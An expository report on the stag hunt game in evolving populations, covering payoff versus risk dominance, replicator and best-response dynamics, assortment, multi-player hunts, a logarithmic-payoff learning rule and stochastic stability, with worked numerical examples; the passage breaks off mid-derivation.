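# The Stag Hunt in Evolving Populations: Two Stable Outcomes, Risk Dominance and the Effects of Timing

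## The stag hunt and its two equilibria

In game theory, the stag hunt is a game in which two players do best by cooperating, but each is safer acting alone. Economists and philosophers use it to model cooperation that benefits everyone who takes part but depends on trust, as when two people row a boat or a team needs effort from every member. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both players cooperate and one in which neither does. Much of the research on it concerns which outcome a pair of players, or a whole population, will reach.

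The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about early humans who cooperated only when they could see an immediate gain. Each man hunting a deer understood that he had to keep his position. But if a hare came within his reach, he went after it "without scruple" and worried little that his companions might lose their prey. Rousseau was writing about short-sightedness, and the passage leaves out much of the information needed to define a game. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) notes that it doesn't give the value of a hare compared with a share of the deer, or the chance that the hunt succeeds if everyone stays put.

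The modern game fills these gaps with assumptions. Two hunters choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, and a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Either can catch a hare alone, but a share of the stag is worth more. The game has four payoffs, shown here with the running example's values in brackets.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
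|---|---|---|
| **Hunter chooses stag** | a (5) | b (0) |
| **Hunter chooses hare** | c (3) | d (3) |

Three conditions make this a stag hunt. Stag is the better choice against a stag hunter (a > c), hare is the better choice against a hare hunter (d > b), and two stag hunters do better than two hare hunters (a > d). Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, uses the same values for a team of workers. Each worker gets 5 if everyone makes a high effort, 3 for making a low effort whatever the others do, and 0 for making a high effort when a colleague does not.

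In the running example a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so c equals d. Skyrms also allows c to be somewhat larger than d, since a hare hunter whose partner is hunting stag has no competition for the hares. This difference matters a good deal once the hunters can talk to each other.

### Two equilibria and a third between them

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. If both hunters go for stag, each earns 5. A hunter who switches to hare gets only 3, so all-stag is a Nash equilibrium. If both hunt hare, each earns 3. A hunter who switches to stag gets 0, so all-hare is a Nash equilibrium too. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter could get 3 instead of 0 by switching to hare, and the hare hunter could get 5 instead of 3 by switching to stag, so this pair of choices is not an equilibrium.

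Both equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone earns less. They can therefore survive some doubt about what the partner will do. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, then stag earns 5p on average and hare earns 3. Stag is the better choice when p is above 0.6, so a stag hunter can tolerate up to a 0.4 chance that the partner will hunt hare, and a hare hunter up to a 0.6 chance that the partner will hunt stag.

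At exactly 0.6 the two choices earn the same, and this gives a third equilibrium. If each hunter picks stag with probability 0.6, neither can improve on that by doing anything else. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. For general payoffs, setting the two averages equal gives

ap + b(1 − p) = cp + d(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The mixed equilibrium is a poor outcome. Both hunters hunt stag only 36 percent of the time, one of them hunts stag alone 48 percent of the time, and each earns 3 on average, no more than a hare is worth. It is also fragile, because a hunter who thinks the probability that the partner will hunt stag is even slightly above 0.6 should always hunt stag. It matters because it marks the border between the other two equilibria.

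In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game about cooperation, the payoffs are ordered differently, with c > a > d > b. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. A stag hunter with a reliable partner has no reason to defect. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, adds a 0.6 chance of another round after each one, and lets players choose between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects. The expected total payoffs are then 5, 1.5, 4.5 and 2.5, which make the game a stag hunt.

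### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of how to choose among equilibria, based partly on two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does. In a stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is always the one in which everyone hunts stag, because a exceeds d.

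Risk dominance depends on what players lose by deviating alone. Under Harsanyi and Selten's test, which van Damme (2002) sets out in *Strategic Equilibrium*, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating. In the running example, either hunter loses 2 by deviating from all-stag and 3 by deviating from all-hare. The products are 4 and 9, so all-hare is risk-dominant.

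When both players face the same payoffs, each product is a square, so it is enough to compare a − c with d − b. The same comparison shows which choice is better for a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Stag earns (a + b)/2 on average and hare earns (c + d)/2, so stag is better if a + b exceeds c + d, which is the same as a − c exceeding d − b. In the running example, the averages are 2.5 for stag and 3 for hare.

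Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance, which compares losses from deviating rather than the payoffs themselves, from a short list of requirements. The most important is that if two games give players the same best reply to every belief, the test should select the same equilibrium in both. Suppose a neighbour pays each hunter 4 whenever that hunter's partner hunts hare. Then b rises from 0 to 4 and d from 3 to 7. Neither hunter's choice affects the payment he receives, so the losses from deviating are still 2 and 3, and stag is still the better choice only when the probability that the partner hunts stag is above 0.6. Risk dominance therefore still favours all-hare, but payoff dominance switches from all-stag to all-hare, since all-hare now pays 7 and all-stag 5. A hunter who cares only about his own best reply has no reason to treat the two games differently, so to him payoff dominance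 looks like a criterion for a group choosing together.

Risk dominance differs from safety in the worst case. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, list the maximin action, which has the best worst case, separately. In the running example, hare is the maximin action because it guarantees 3, while stag can yield 0. If a hare is worth only 2, hare is still the maximin action, but all-stag becomes risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. A hunter now loses 3 by deviating from all-stag and 2 by deviating from all-hare, so the products of the two hunters' losses are 9 and 4. Equivalently, a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either action expects 2.5 from stag and 2 from hare. With the other payoffs unchanged, all-stag is risk-dominant when a hare is worth less than 2.5, and all-hare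 is when it is worth more.

So the two criteria need not conflict in a stag hunt. Some writers use the name only for games in which they do. This report uses a broader definition, as does *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), under which stag may or may not be risk-dominant.

### Why rationality does not settle the choice

Mailath imagines two colleagues, Bruce and Sheila. Bruce works hard because he expects everyone else to, while Sheila slacks because she expects everyone else to slack. Both choose rationally given what they expect, but the result is not an equilibrium because their expectations are wrong. Knowing that a partner is rational is not enough to predict the partner's choice, since a rational partner hunts stag or hare depending on what he expects the other player to do.

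The case for payoff dominance is that all-stag stands out as the best outcome for both players. Each can see this and can see that the other sees it, so Harsanyi and Selten thought that they "should not have any trouble coordinating their expectations" on it. Their theory gave payoff dominance priority where the two criteria disagreed. Van Damme finds their arguments for this unconvincing. Harsanyi and Selten reason as though the pair chose together, but each hunter chooses alone and bears the loss alone if the other stays away.

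Whether the hunters can rely on an agreement to hunt stag depends on the payoffs. In the running example, a hunter who secretly intends to take a hare gets 3 whatever his partner does, so he gains nothing by luring his partner into the stag hunt. Mailath expects a small team to reach such an agreement and keep it. Robert Aumann showed in 1990 that a small change in the payoffs can undermine the agreement. If c rises from 3 to 4, a hare is worth more when the partner hunts stag than when he hunts hare. Each hunter then wants his partner to hunt stag whatever he plans to do himself, so he will promise to hunt stag in either case, and his promise conveys no information about his plans.

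Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, describes a reply by Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, who accepted the force of Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would work anyway. A hunter who expects his partner to believe a promise to hunt stag does best by keeping it, so it is consistent for people to make such promises, believe them and keep them. It is also consistent for everyone to ignore them. Hunters who can talk therefore still have to form expectations, now about whether promises will be believed.

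Harsanyi came to agree with Aumann. Charness quotes him as resolving to "use only risk dominance as choice criterion among different equilibria". *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from this how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable one.

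Van Damme and Hans Carlsson developed a separate argument for risk dominance that starts from slight uncertainty about the payoffs. In the running example, suppose the value of a hare varies from one occasion to the next, and each hunter sees it with his own small error. Anyone who sees a value well above 5 hunts hare, because a shared stag is worth only 5. A hunter who sees a value just under 5 thinks his partner is about as likely to have seen a higher value as a lower one. The partner therefore hunts hare with a probability of at least about one half, so hunting stag is worth at most about 2.5 on average, and this hunter also chooses hare. The same reasoning then applies to a hunter who sees a slightly lower value, and so on down to 2.5.

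Similarly, a hunter who sees a hare worth less than nothing hunts stag, and the same reasoning extends this choice upwards to every value below 2.5. The two chains of reasoning meet at 2.5, where risk dominance switches from stag to hare. With a hare worth 3, both hunters take the hare, even though each may be nearly certain that they would both do better hunting stag together.

That result depends on what the players can observe. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, studies hunters who must prepare before they act, and who can imperfectly observe each other's preparations and revise their plans. Given small random errors by the players, the chance that both hunt stag approaches certainty in every equilibrium as these observations become easier to obtain and more precise, even when all-hare is risk-dominant. Preparations can be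 evidence of what someone is about to do in a way that Aumann's promises cannot. Both criteria therefore need some assumption beyond rationality about what the players know or expect.

### From two hunters to a population

Suppose the members of a large population play the game in random pairs, each hunting either stag or hare. If a share x of them hunt stag, a stag hunter meets another stag hunter with probability x and earns 5x on average, while a hare hunter earns 3. The two earn the same when x is 0.6.

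This share is the threshold, written x*, and its formula is the one for the mixed equilibrium:

x* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The algebra is the same for a population, but the threshold of 0.6 now refers to the share of people currently hunting stag rather than a hunter's confidence in the partner. Nobody needs to know this share. Mailath's players need only notice which behaviour has been successful and copy it. If the more successful strategy spreads (the replicator dynamics will give the exact rule), a population that starts above the threshold moves towards all-stag and one that starts below it moves towards all-hare.

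An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. In the running example, the all-hare basin runs from 0 to 0.6 and the all-stag basin from 0.6 to 1. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger basin.

| Game | a, b, c, d | a − c | d − b | Threshold | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5, 0, 3, 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | all-hare |
| Hare worth 2 | 5, 0, 2, 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | all-stag |
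| Aumann's objection applies | 5, 0, 4, 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | all-hare |
| Skyrms's numbers | 4, 0, 3, 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | all-hare |

Experimenters also use the word "basin" for beliefs. For Dal Bó and colleagues, the size of stag's basin is the highest probability of meeting a hare hunter at which stag is still worth choosing, which is 0.4 in the running example. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) uses the same definition and counts stag as risk-dominant when its basin exceeds one half. In both senses of the word, the size of stag's basin is one minus the threshold.

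A population hunting in pairs also differs from a single large hunt like Rousseau's, in which every man had to stay at his post to catch the deer. If ten hunters all had to stay, with the same payoffs of 5, 0 and 3, each would need a 0.6 chance that all nine others stayed to justify hunting stag. If the others decided independently, each of them would have to stay about 94 percent of the time. Random pairing requires much less reliability, since a stag hunter needs only one willing partner at a time.

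The probability of an outcome depends on where populations start as well as on the size of the outcome's basin. If the starting share of stag hunters were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the running example would end in all-hare 60 percent of the time, but a real population's starting share depends on its history. Two villages with the same payoffs, one starting with 59 percent stag hunters and the other with 61, will end up at opposite extremes unless a chance event moves one of them across the 60 percent threshold.

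## How copying success produces two stable outcomes

Suppose that from time to time a hunter picks another member of the population at random and compares the average payoffs of their strategies. He switches only if the other strategy has a higher payoff, with a probability proportional to the difference. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show that this rule, known as proportional imitation, leads to the replicator equation, the most widely used model of how strategies spread.

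A switch can happen only when a hunter of one kind looks at a hunter of the other kind. Hare hunters make up a share 1 − x of the population, and a random glance falls on a stag hunter with probability x, so hare hunters look at stag hunters at a rate proportional to x(1 − x). Stag hunters look at hare hunters equally often. If stag pays more, only the hare hunters switch, and if hare pays more, only the stag hunters do. With a suitable unit of time, the share of stag hunters therefore changes at the rate

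dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (stag's average payoff − hare's average payoff).

Stag earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and hare earns cx + d(1 − x). Subtracting gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − c)x − (d − b)(1 − x)],

which in the running example is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 3).

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker had derived the same equation in 1978 from reproduction rather than imitation. In their version, offspring inherit their parents' strategy, and each strategy's per-capita growth rate equals its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Both versions assume a population so large that chance effects average out.

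### Rest points and stability

The population stops changing when any of the three factors is zero, at x = 0, x = 0.6 or x = 1. Checking whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks at each of these rest points shows which are stable.

Near x = 0, the factors 1 − x and 5x − 3 are close to 1 and −3, so dx/dt is about −3x, and a few stag hunters among hare hunters dwindle exponentially at a rate of 3. Near x = 1, a small share of hare hunters dwindles exponentially at a rate of 2. If x is a small distance e above 0.6, dx/dt is about 0.6 × 0.4 × 5e, or 1.2e, so the distance grows. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this pattern, with two stable extremes and an unstable point between them, bistability.

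For general payoffs, a slightly disturbed population returns to all-hare at rate d − b and to all-stag at rate a − c. These rates equal what a player loses by deviating alone from each state, the two losses that are compared to determine risk dominance. In the running example, all-hare is risk dominant, so it also recovers faster from small disturbances. The share of a few intruders halves in about 0.23 units of time at all-hare and 0.35 at all-stag.

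Two populations that start close together on either side of the threshold separate slowly at first and then quickly.

| Time | Share of stag hunters, starting at 0.55 | Share of stag hunters, starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.981 |

At the start, hunting stag earns 2.75 in the first population and 3.25 in the second, while hunting hare earns 3 in both. The difference is only a quarter of a point, so the incentive to switch is weak at first. As stag hunters in the first population switch to hare, those who remain find fewer partners and earn less, which makes further switching more likely. In the second population, each hare hunter who switches to stag raises the payoff for the other stag hunters.

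It is often easier to follow the odds of meeting a stag hunter, x/(1 − x), than the share itself. Dividing the replicator equation by x(1 − x) gives

d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = stag's average payoff − hare's average payoff.

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, changes at a rate equal to the payoff difference, which is 5x − 3 in the running example. Near all-hare, the log-odds fall by almost 3 per unit of time, so the odds shrink nearly twentyfold in that time. The odds never reach zero, so a population under this equation approaches an extreme but never reaches it.

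### Why the boundary is the mixed equilibrium

The log-odds form also shows why the border between the two basins is at the mixed equilibrium of the two-player game. The direction of change depends only on the payoff difference, which is zero at the value of x that would leave a single hunter indifferent between the two strategies.

The details of copying therefore affect how fast the population changes more than where it ends up. If hunters always switch when they see a method with a higher payoff, however small the gain, the log-odds change at a constant speed, but the border stays at 0.6. Skyrms points out that no deterministic rule under which better-than-average strategies become more common can move a population from near all-hare to all-stag.

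The dividing line is still at 0.6 when players calculate their best reply instead of copying success. In best-response dynamics, a small fraction of the population revises at each moment, choosing the best reply to the current mix. Above 0.6 they all choose stag, so dx/dt = 1 − x, and below 0.6 they all choose hare, so dx/dt = −x. After one unit of time, a population that began at 0.65 has reached 0.87, and one that began at 0.55 has fallen to 0.20. Hofbauer and Sigmund find that with two strategies this model differs from the replicator equation only in details. For example, a population at exactly 0.6 can stay there for a while and then leave in either direction. But *Basins of Attraction* constructs three-strategy games in which the basins under the two rules barely overlap.

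The threshold exceeds one half exactly when d − b exceeds a − c, so the risk-dominant outcome always has the larger basin under the replicator equation. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) defines the risk-dominant strategy as the one with the larger basin.

That usage is harmless for one population playing in random pairs, but the two ideas no longer match exactly even in slightly different settings. If villagers always hunt with herders and each group copies only its own members, the state of the system is a pair of shares, one for each group, and a basin is a region of a square. With the running example's payoffs, all-stag's basin covers about 0.355 of the square, compared with 0.4 for a single population. For a threshold of two thirds, *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games via Computing Regions* (2014) derives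 the exact area, which is about 0.264, compared with one third for a single population.

The risk-dominant equilibrium still has the larger basin in these two cases because both groups have the same payoffs. When payoffs differ between groups, risk dominance alone may not guarantee this. *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2015) proves that a risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin if the system also converges to it when both groups start evenly split between the two strategies.

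### Moving the boundary through payoffs and partners

In the running example, a population with a 0.55 share of stag hunters is heading for all-hare, but a change in any of the four payoffs could send it toward all-stag instead. The threshold falls to one half if a shared stag is worth 6 instead of 5, if a lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of nothing, or if hunters who desert a willing partner pay a fine of 1, which lowers c from 3 to 2 without changing d.

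Adding the same amount to both payoffs against a given kind of partner, as the neighbour's payment of 4 does, doesn't change how the population evolves, because the amount cancels out of the payoff difference. A population at 0.65 still moves to all-stag at the same speed.

Changing who meets whom can move the boundary even if the payoffs stay fixed. Hunters may meet other hunters more often than they would by chance, which is called assortment. *Positive negative selective assortment* distinguishes two sources of it. Structural assortment arises when players interact and copy locally, so neighbours tend to be alike. Selective assortment arises when players can observe a few potential partners and choose among them.

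The standard model, due to Ilan Eshel and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, has a single parameter, r. A player meets someone of his own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A stag hunter then meets another stag hunter with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a hare hunter meets a stag hunter with probability (1 − r)x. These probabilities differ by r, whatever the value of x. Bergstrom built an index of assortativity in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* to study how such encounters sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

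In the stag hunt, the payoff difference becomes

(1 − r)[(a − c)x − (d − b)(1 − x)] + r(a − d).

The first part is the old difference, scaled down because random meetings are rarer. The second is the advantage of meeting one's own type, which always favours stag because a exceeds d. Setting the sum to zero gives the new threshold,

x* − [r/(1 − r)] × (a − d)/((a − c) + (d − b)).

In the running example, this simplifies to (0.6 − r)/(1 − r). With r = 0.1 the threshold is 0.556, so the population at 0.55 still falls just short. The threshold drops to 0.5 with r = 0.2 and to one third with r = 0.4. It reaches zero at r = 0.6, and above that even a few stag hunters can invade a population of hare hunters.

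For general payoffs, the threshold reaches zero when the assortment r is (d − b)/(a − b). This doesn't depend on c, because hare hunters almost never meet a stag hunter when stag hunters are rare. Raising c from 3 to 4, the change that undermines promises to hunt stag, therefore raises the threshold under random pairing but leaves the assortment that stag hunters need to invade at 0.6.

When r is between 0.2 and 0.6, all-stag has the larger basin although all-hare is still risk-dominant in the game that each pair plays. If assortment is treated as part of the payoffs, the risk-dominant outcome is again the one with the larger basin. With r = 0.2, for instance, a stag hunter earns an average of 1 when almost everyone else hunts hare, because a fifth of its meetings are with other stag hunters. Replacing b = 0 with b = 1 gives a game with a threshold of one half, so neither outcome is risk-dominant.

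Competition within each type can put the more common type at a disadvantage. Kuperman (2026), in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics*, adds birth rates to the payoffs. Members of each type mate and compete for space or food only with their own kind, so a rare type has more trouble finding mates but suffers less from crowding. When the total population is fixed, the second effect is always larger, so the rarer strategy gets a bonus. If the losses from deviating are small compared with the highest possible birth rate, a stag hunt can gain a third stable outcome in which both strategies persist. The running example, with losses of 2 and 3 and a highest birth rate of 1, still has only two stable outcomes. Its threshold rises because stag hunters are the more common type near the old threshold and so suffer more from crowding. If mates are easy to find, the new threshold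 is about two thirds.

### Groups of more than two

When lionesses in Namibia's Etosha National Park hunt in groups, two attack a herd from the sides while one or two others wait in the centre for the animals to run towards them. This is impossible with two lionesses, works with three and works better with four. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009) use this example in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* to motivate a stag hunt that needs a minimum number of participants, which can be smaller than the group.

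Groups of N players form at random. Each player who joins the hunt contributes 1 unit of payoff, and the hunt needs at least M participants. If k players join and k is less than M, the hunt produces nothing and each participant loses 1. If k is at least M, the hunt produces kF, where F is the return on each unit contributed, and all N members share it equally. Those who stayed out get kF/N, and those who joined get kF/N − 1.

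The running example uses N = M = 2, a cost of 3 and a return of 5/3, and adds 3 to every payoff. Two hunters who contribute 3 each produce 10 and split it equally. Each gets 5, minus the cost of 3, plus the added 3, for a payoff of 5. A lone hunter ends with 0, and a player who stays out of a failed hunt ends with 3.

In larger groups, the value of joining depends on what the other N − 1 members do. If exactly M − 1 of them take part, one more participant makes the hunt succeed and gains a share MF/N. If M or more already take part, he recovers only F/N, his own share of what he adds. Participation therefore pays better than staying out when (F/N)R(x) exceeds 1, where

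R(x) = Prob(at least M others join) + M × Prob(exactly M − 1 others join).

If every member is needed, so that M = N, then R(x) = Nx^(N − 1). There is one unstable rest point, at x = (1/F)^(1/(N − 1)), as long as F exceeds 1. With F = 5/3, this gives the running example's figures of 0.6 for a pair and about 0.94 for a group of ten. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) shows that every game of this kind in which all members are needed has the two-player pattern of two stable extremes and one threshold.

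If the hunt can succeed without some members, an extra participant is sometimes not needed. In that case, R(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak at x = M/N, then falls to 1 at x = 1. The number of times it crosses N/F determines which outcomes are possible for the population.

| Return F/N | Rest points between 0 and 1 | Possible long-run outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/R(M/N) | None | No one hunts |
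| Above 1/R(M/N) and below 1 | An unstable one below M/N and a stable one above it | No one hunts, or a stable mixture |
| Above 1 | An unstable one below M/N | No one hunts, or everyone does |

At the critical value 1/R(M/N), the two rest points merge at M/N. The published article gives this value as R(M/N), but Pacheco and colleagues prove in their supplement that it is 1/R(M/N).

The simplest example is a boat with three people, at least two of whom must row. Here R(x) = 4x − 3x², which peaks at 4/3 when x = 2/3, so rowing can't survive unless F exceeds 2.25. With F = 2.4, the rest points are 1/2 and 5/6. A population that starts with more than half its members willing to row settles at 5/6 rather than full participation, because someone in a boat with two other rowers gets 1.6 by not rowing and 1.4 by joining in. With F = 4, rowing gives the higher payoff even when the other two row,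 and the population reaches full participation from any starting fraction above about 0.23.

Groups can also have a threshold without requiring a minimum number of contributors. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) studies contributions whose combined return is nonlinear, and finds a range of returns over which full defection and full cooperation are both stable. The linear version of that game has no isolated rest point between these extremes.

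Small populations make cooperation harder, which is easiest to see when the game is played in pairs. Nobody can be his own partner, so in a population of Z players a stag hunter meets slightly fewer stag hunters than a hare hunter does. This amounts to negative assortment, with r = −1/(Z − 1). In a population of ten, it raises the running example's threshold from 0.6 to 0.64, so hunting stag has the higher payoff only when at least seven of the ten players hunt stag.

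The effect is much stronger when the group is nearly as large as the population. If everyone belongs to the same group, all receive the same share of the catch but only participants bear the cost, so those who stay out always do better. Pacheco and colleagues calculate that, for groups of ten with a minimum of five participants and F = 12, there is a single threshold both in a very large population and in a population of forty. In a population of twenty, participants do better only when close to half the players take part. With F = 8, the threshold and the stable mixture appear together once the population passes a critical size. In finite populations, these points show only the direction of selection, since chance will eventually lead to everyone or no one taking part.

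### A learning rule that reverses the basins

In all these models, strategies grow according to their average payoffs. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (October 2026) change only this rule in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*. Using the running example's payoffs of 5, 0, 3 and 3, they find that the boundary falls from 0.600 to about 0.430. All-stag then has the larger basin, even though all-hare is still risk-dominant.

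Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start from the log-odds form of the replicator equation, in which the log-odds change by the payoff difference. Bayes' rule similarly adds the evidence for one hypothesis over another to the log-odds between them, so the payoff difference corresponds to evidence. Evidence is usually measured as a difference between log-likelihoods. To make the payoff difference behave like one, they adopt a payoff that Ay and Erb proposed in 2005, which replaces the probabilities in the average with their logarithms.

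The model describes a single player who is planning a move. He holds an intention, his own probability of hunting stag, and a prediction of his partner's, and he revises each in the light of the other. If both start at the same value y, they stay equal. Ordinary average payoffs would give stag 5y and hare 3y + 3(1 − y). The logarithmic version gives stag 5 ln y and hare 3 ln y + 3 ln(1 − y), so that

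d/dt ln(y/(1 − y)) = 2 ln y − 3 ln(1 − y).

The right-hand side is zero when y² = (1 − y)³, at about 0.430. Both extremes remain stable.

The boundary moves because the payoffs now act as counts of what the partner will do. Stag's payoffs of 5 and 0 represent a prediction of five stag hunts and no hare hunts, which has probability y⁵. Hare's payoffs of 3 and 3 represent a prediction of three stag hunts and three hare hunts in a particular order, which has probability y³(1 − y)³. If the partner is equally likely to hunt either, these probabilities are 1/32 and 1/64. Stag comes out ahead because its payoffs add up to 5 and hare's to 6, and at these odds each additional predicted hunt halves the probability.

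But the larger total also makes hare risk-dominant, since hare earns 6/2 on average and stag earns 5/2 when the other player is equally likely to choose either. In any stag hunt where both players have the same payoffs, the logarithmic rule gives the risk-dominant outcome the smaller basin. For example, if a hare is worth 2, stag becomes risk-dominant and the boundary moves from 0.4 to about 0.57. The two rules agree only when the losses from deviating are equal and the boundary is at one half.

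Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also cover cases where intentions and predictions start out unequal. They look at the states in which the two probabilities of hunting stag add up to 1. From there, the sum falls with average payoffs and rises with logarithmic payoffs. They use this to prove that the all-stag basin covers less than half of all starting points with average payoffs and more than half with logarithmic payoffs.

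Risk dominance depends only on the payoffs, but the size of a basin also depends on how players respond to them. The 2018 definition equates risk dominance with having the larger basin, so in the same game stag would be risk-dominant under one learning rule and hare under the other. The larger basin is better understood as a consequence of risk dominance under rules that follow average payoffs.

The figure of 0.430 itself deserves less weight because it depends on counting the partner's actions in a particular order. Three stag hunts and three hare hunts can occur in 20 orders, but five stag hunts can occur in only one. Allowing for this changes the condition to y² = 20(1 − y)³ and moves the boundary to about 0.71, which gives all-hare the larger basin again. Also adding 1 to every payoff, which should make no difference, moves the boundary to about 0.65.

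The logarithmic rule is also a poor guide to what a player should do. At the rule's rest point of 0.430, stag earns an average of 2.15 and hare earns 3, so this point isn't a Nash equilibrium. The rule leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and to mutual defection in a game where cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present it as a possible description of learners and warn against treating it as a superior way to reason. They suggest testing for it in Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Both rules produce endless cycles in that game, but every cycle takes the same time under the logarithmic rule, while wider cycles take longer under the rule that uses average payoffs.

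## Why chance tends to favour the less risky equilibrium

Under the replicator equation, a population that starts below the threshold of 0.6 goes to all-hare and never comes back. For a large population, this is accurate over any fixed period. Sandholm's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* surveys models in which individual players revise their choices at random moments. It includes a theorem that, for any fixed length of time and any margin of error, the chance that the population strays from the equation's path by more than that margin goes to zero as the population grows.

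The theorem does not extend to an unlimited time. If each player occasionally makes a mistake, enough of them will eventually do so at the same time to push the population across the threshold. Over a very long time the population reaches both outcomes repeatedly, and the important quantity is the share of time it spends in each.

Foster and Young's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990) introduced the concept of stochastic stability for this situation. A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as random mistakes become vanishingly rare. This is more demanding than resisting a small disturbance. In the running example, all-stag and all-hare both resist small disturbances, but only one of them is stochastically stable in the standard model.

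### Counting mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a fixed number of players who meet at random. In each period, the number of players using the strategy that currently earns more increases. Each player also has a small probability ε of ending up with the other strategy, through a slip, an experiment or replacement by a newcomer who doesn't know the local custom. Because these random changes can take the population from any state to any other, the share of time it spends in each state over the long run doesn't depend on where it started.

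Suppose 100 players with the running example's payoffs each choose the best reply to the other 99. A hare hunter will switch to stag only if at least 60 of the others hunt stag, since 59 out of 99 is just under 0.6. If everyone hunts hare, 60 players must therefore switch by mistake before anyone else has a reason to follow. If everyone hunts stag, 40 mistakes are enough, because each of the 60 remaining stag hunters then sees only 59 others and would do better hunting hare.

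The probability of 60 mistakes in one period is roughly proportional to ε⁶⁰, and that of 40 mistakes to ε⁴⁰. There are as many ways to pick 60 players out of 100 as to pick 40, so the number of combinations doesn't affect the comparison. The population therefore spends about ε²⁰ times as long in all-stag as in all-hare. If players err one time in a hundred, this ratio is about 10⁻⁴⁰. The ratio goes to zero as ε does, so all-hare is the only stochastically stable state.

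For other payoffs, the population leaves all-hare if a share x* of its members make mistakes, and leaves all-stag if a share 1 − x* do. Weidenholzer (2010) explains in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that only the risk-dominant equilibrium therefore survives in any sufficiently large population. Payoff dominance plays no part, because whether a is 5 or 50 matters only through its effect on the threshold.

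Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 with a different model, intended for players in distinct roles such as buyers and sellers. In each period, one member of each group looks at a random sample of recent plays and plays the best reply to it. If the sample contains nine plays, four mistaken hare hunts can be enough to make a player switch to hare when everyone has been hunting stag, while it takes six mistaken stag hunts to make a player switch to stag when everyone has been hunting hare. The number of mistakes needed depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of people in the group.

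Both models assume that players respond to fairly reliable information about what others are doing. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo obtained the payoff-dominant outcome in a model where players meet at random and imitate successful individuals. Their result depends on how many games players play between revising their strategies.

### How long the prediction takes to come true

Suppose everyone revises in every period and errs one time in ten, a high rate. In a population of ten where everyone hunts stag, it takes about 80 periods on average before four people err in the same period, which is enough to end that equilibrium. In a population of 100, it takes 40 simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait is about 3 × 10¹⁴ periods. When mistakes are rare, halving their rate multiplies the wait in the larger population by about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion.

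Mailath and colleagues recognised this difficulty. Weidenholzer recounts their example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient, but which has so many users that independent mistakes will not replace it in any reasonable time. Ellison (1993) concludes more generally, in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, that when a large population mixes uniformly, its history largely determines how it plays. The two villages that started with 59 and 61 percent stag hunters will stay at opposite extremes for longer than anyone could observe them.

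If the population grows, history can decide the outcome permanently. Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, find that growth in proportion to the logarithm of time, which is extremely slow, is enough. A rough calculation shows why. If the population at time t is k ln t, the chance that 40 percent of it errs at once is about

ε^(0.4k ln t) = t^(−0.4k ln(1/ε)).

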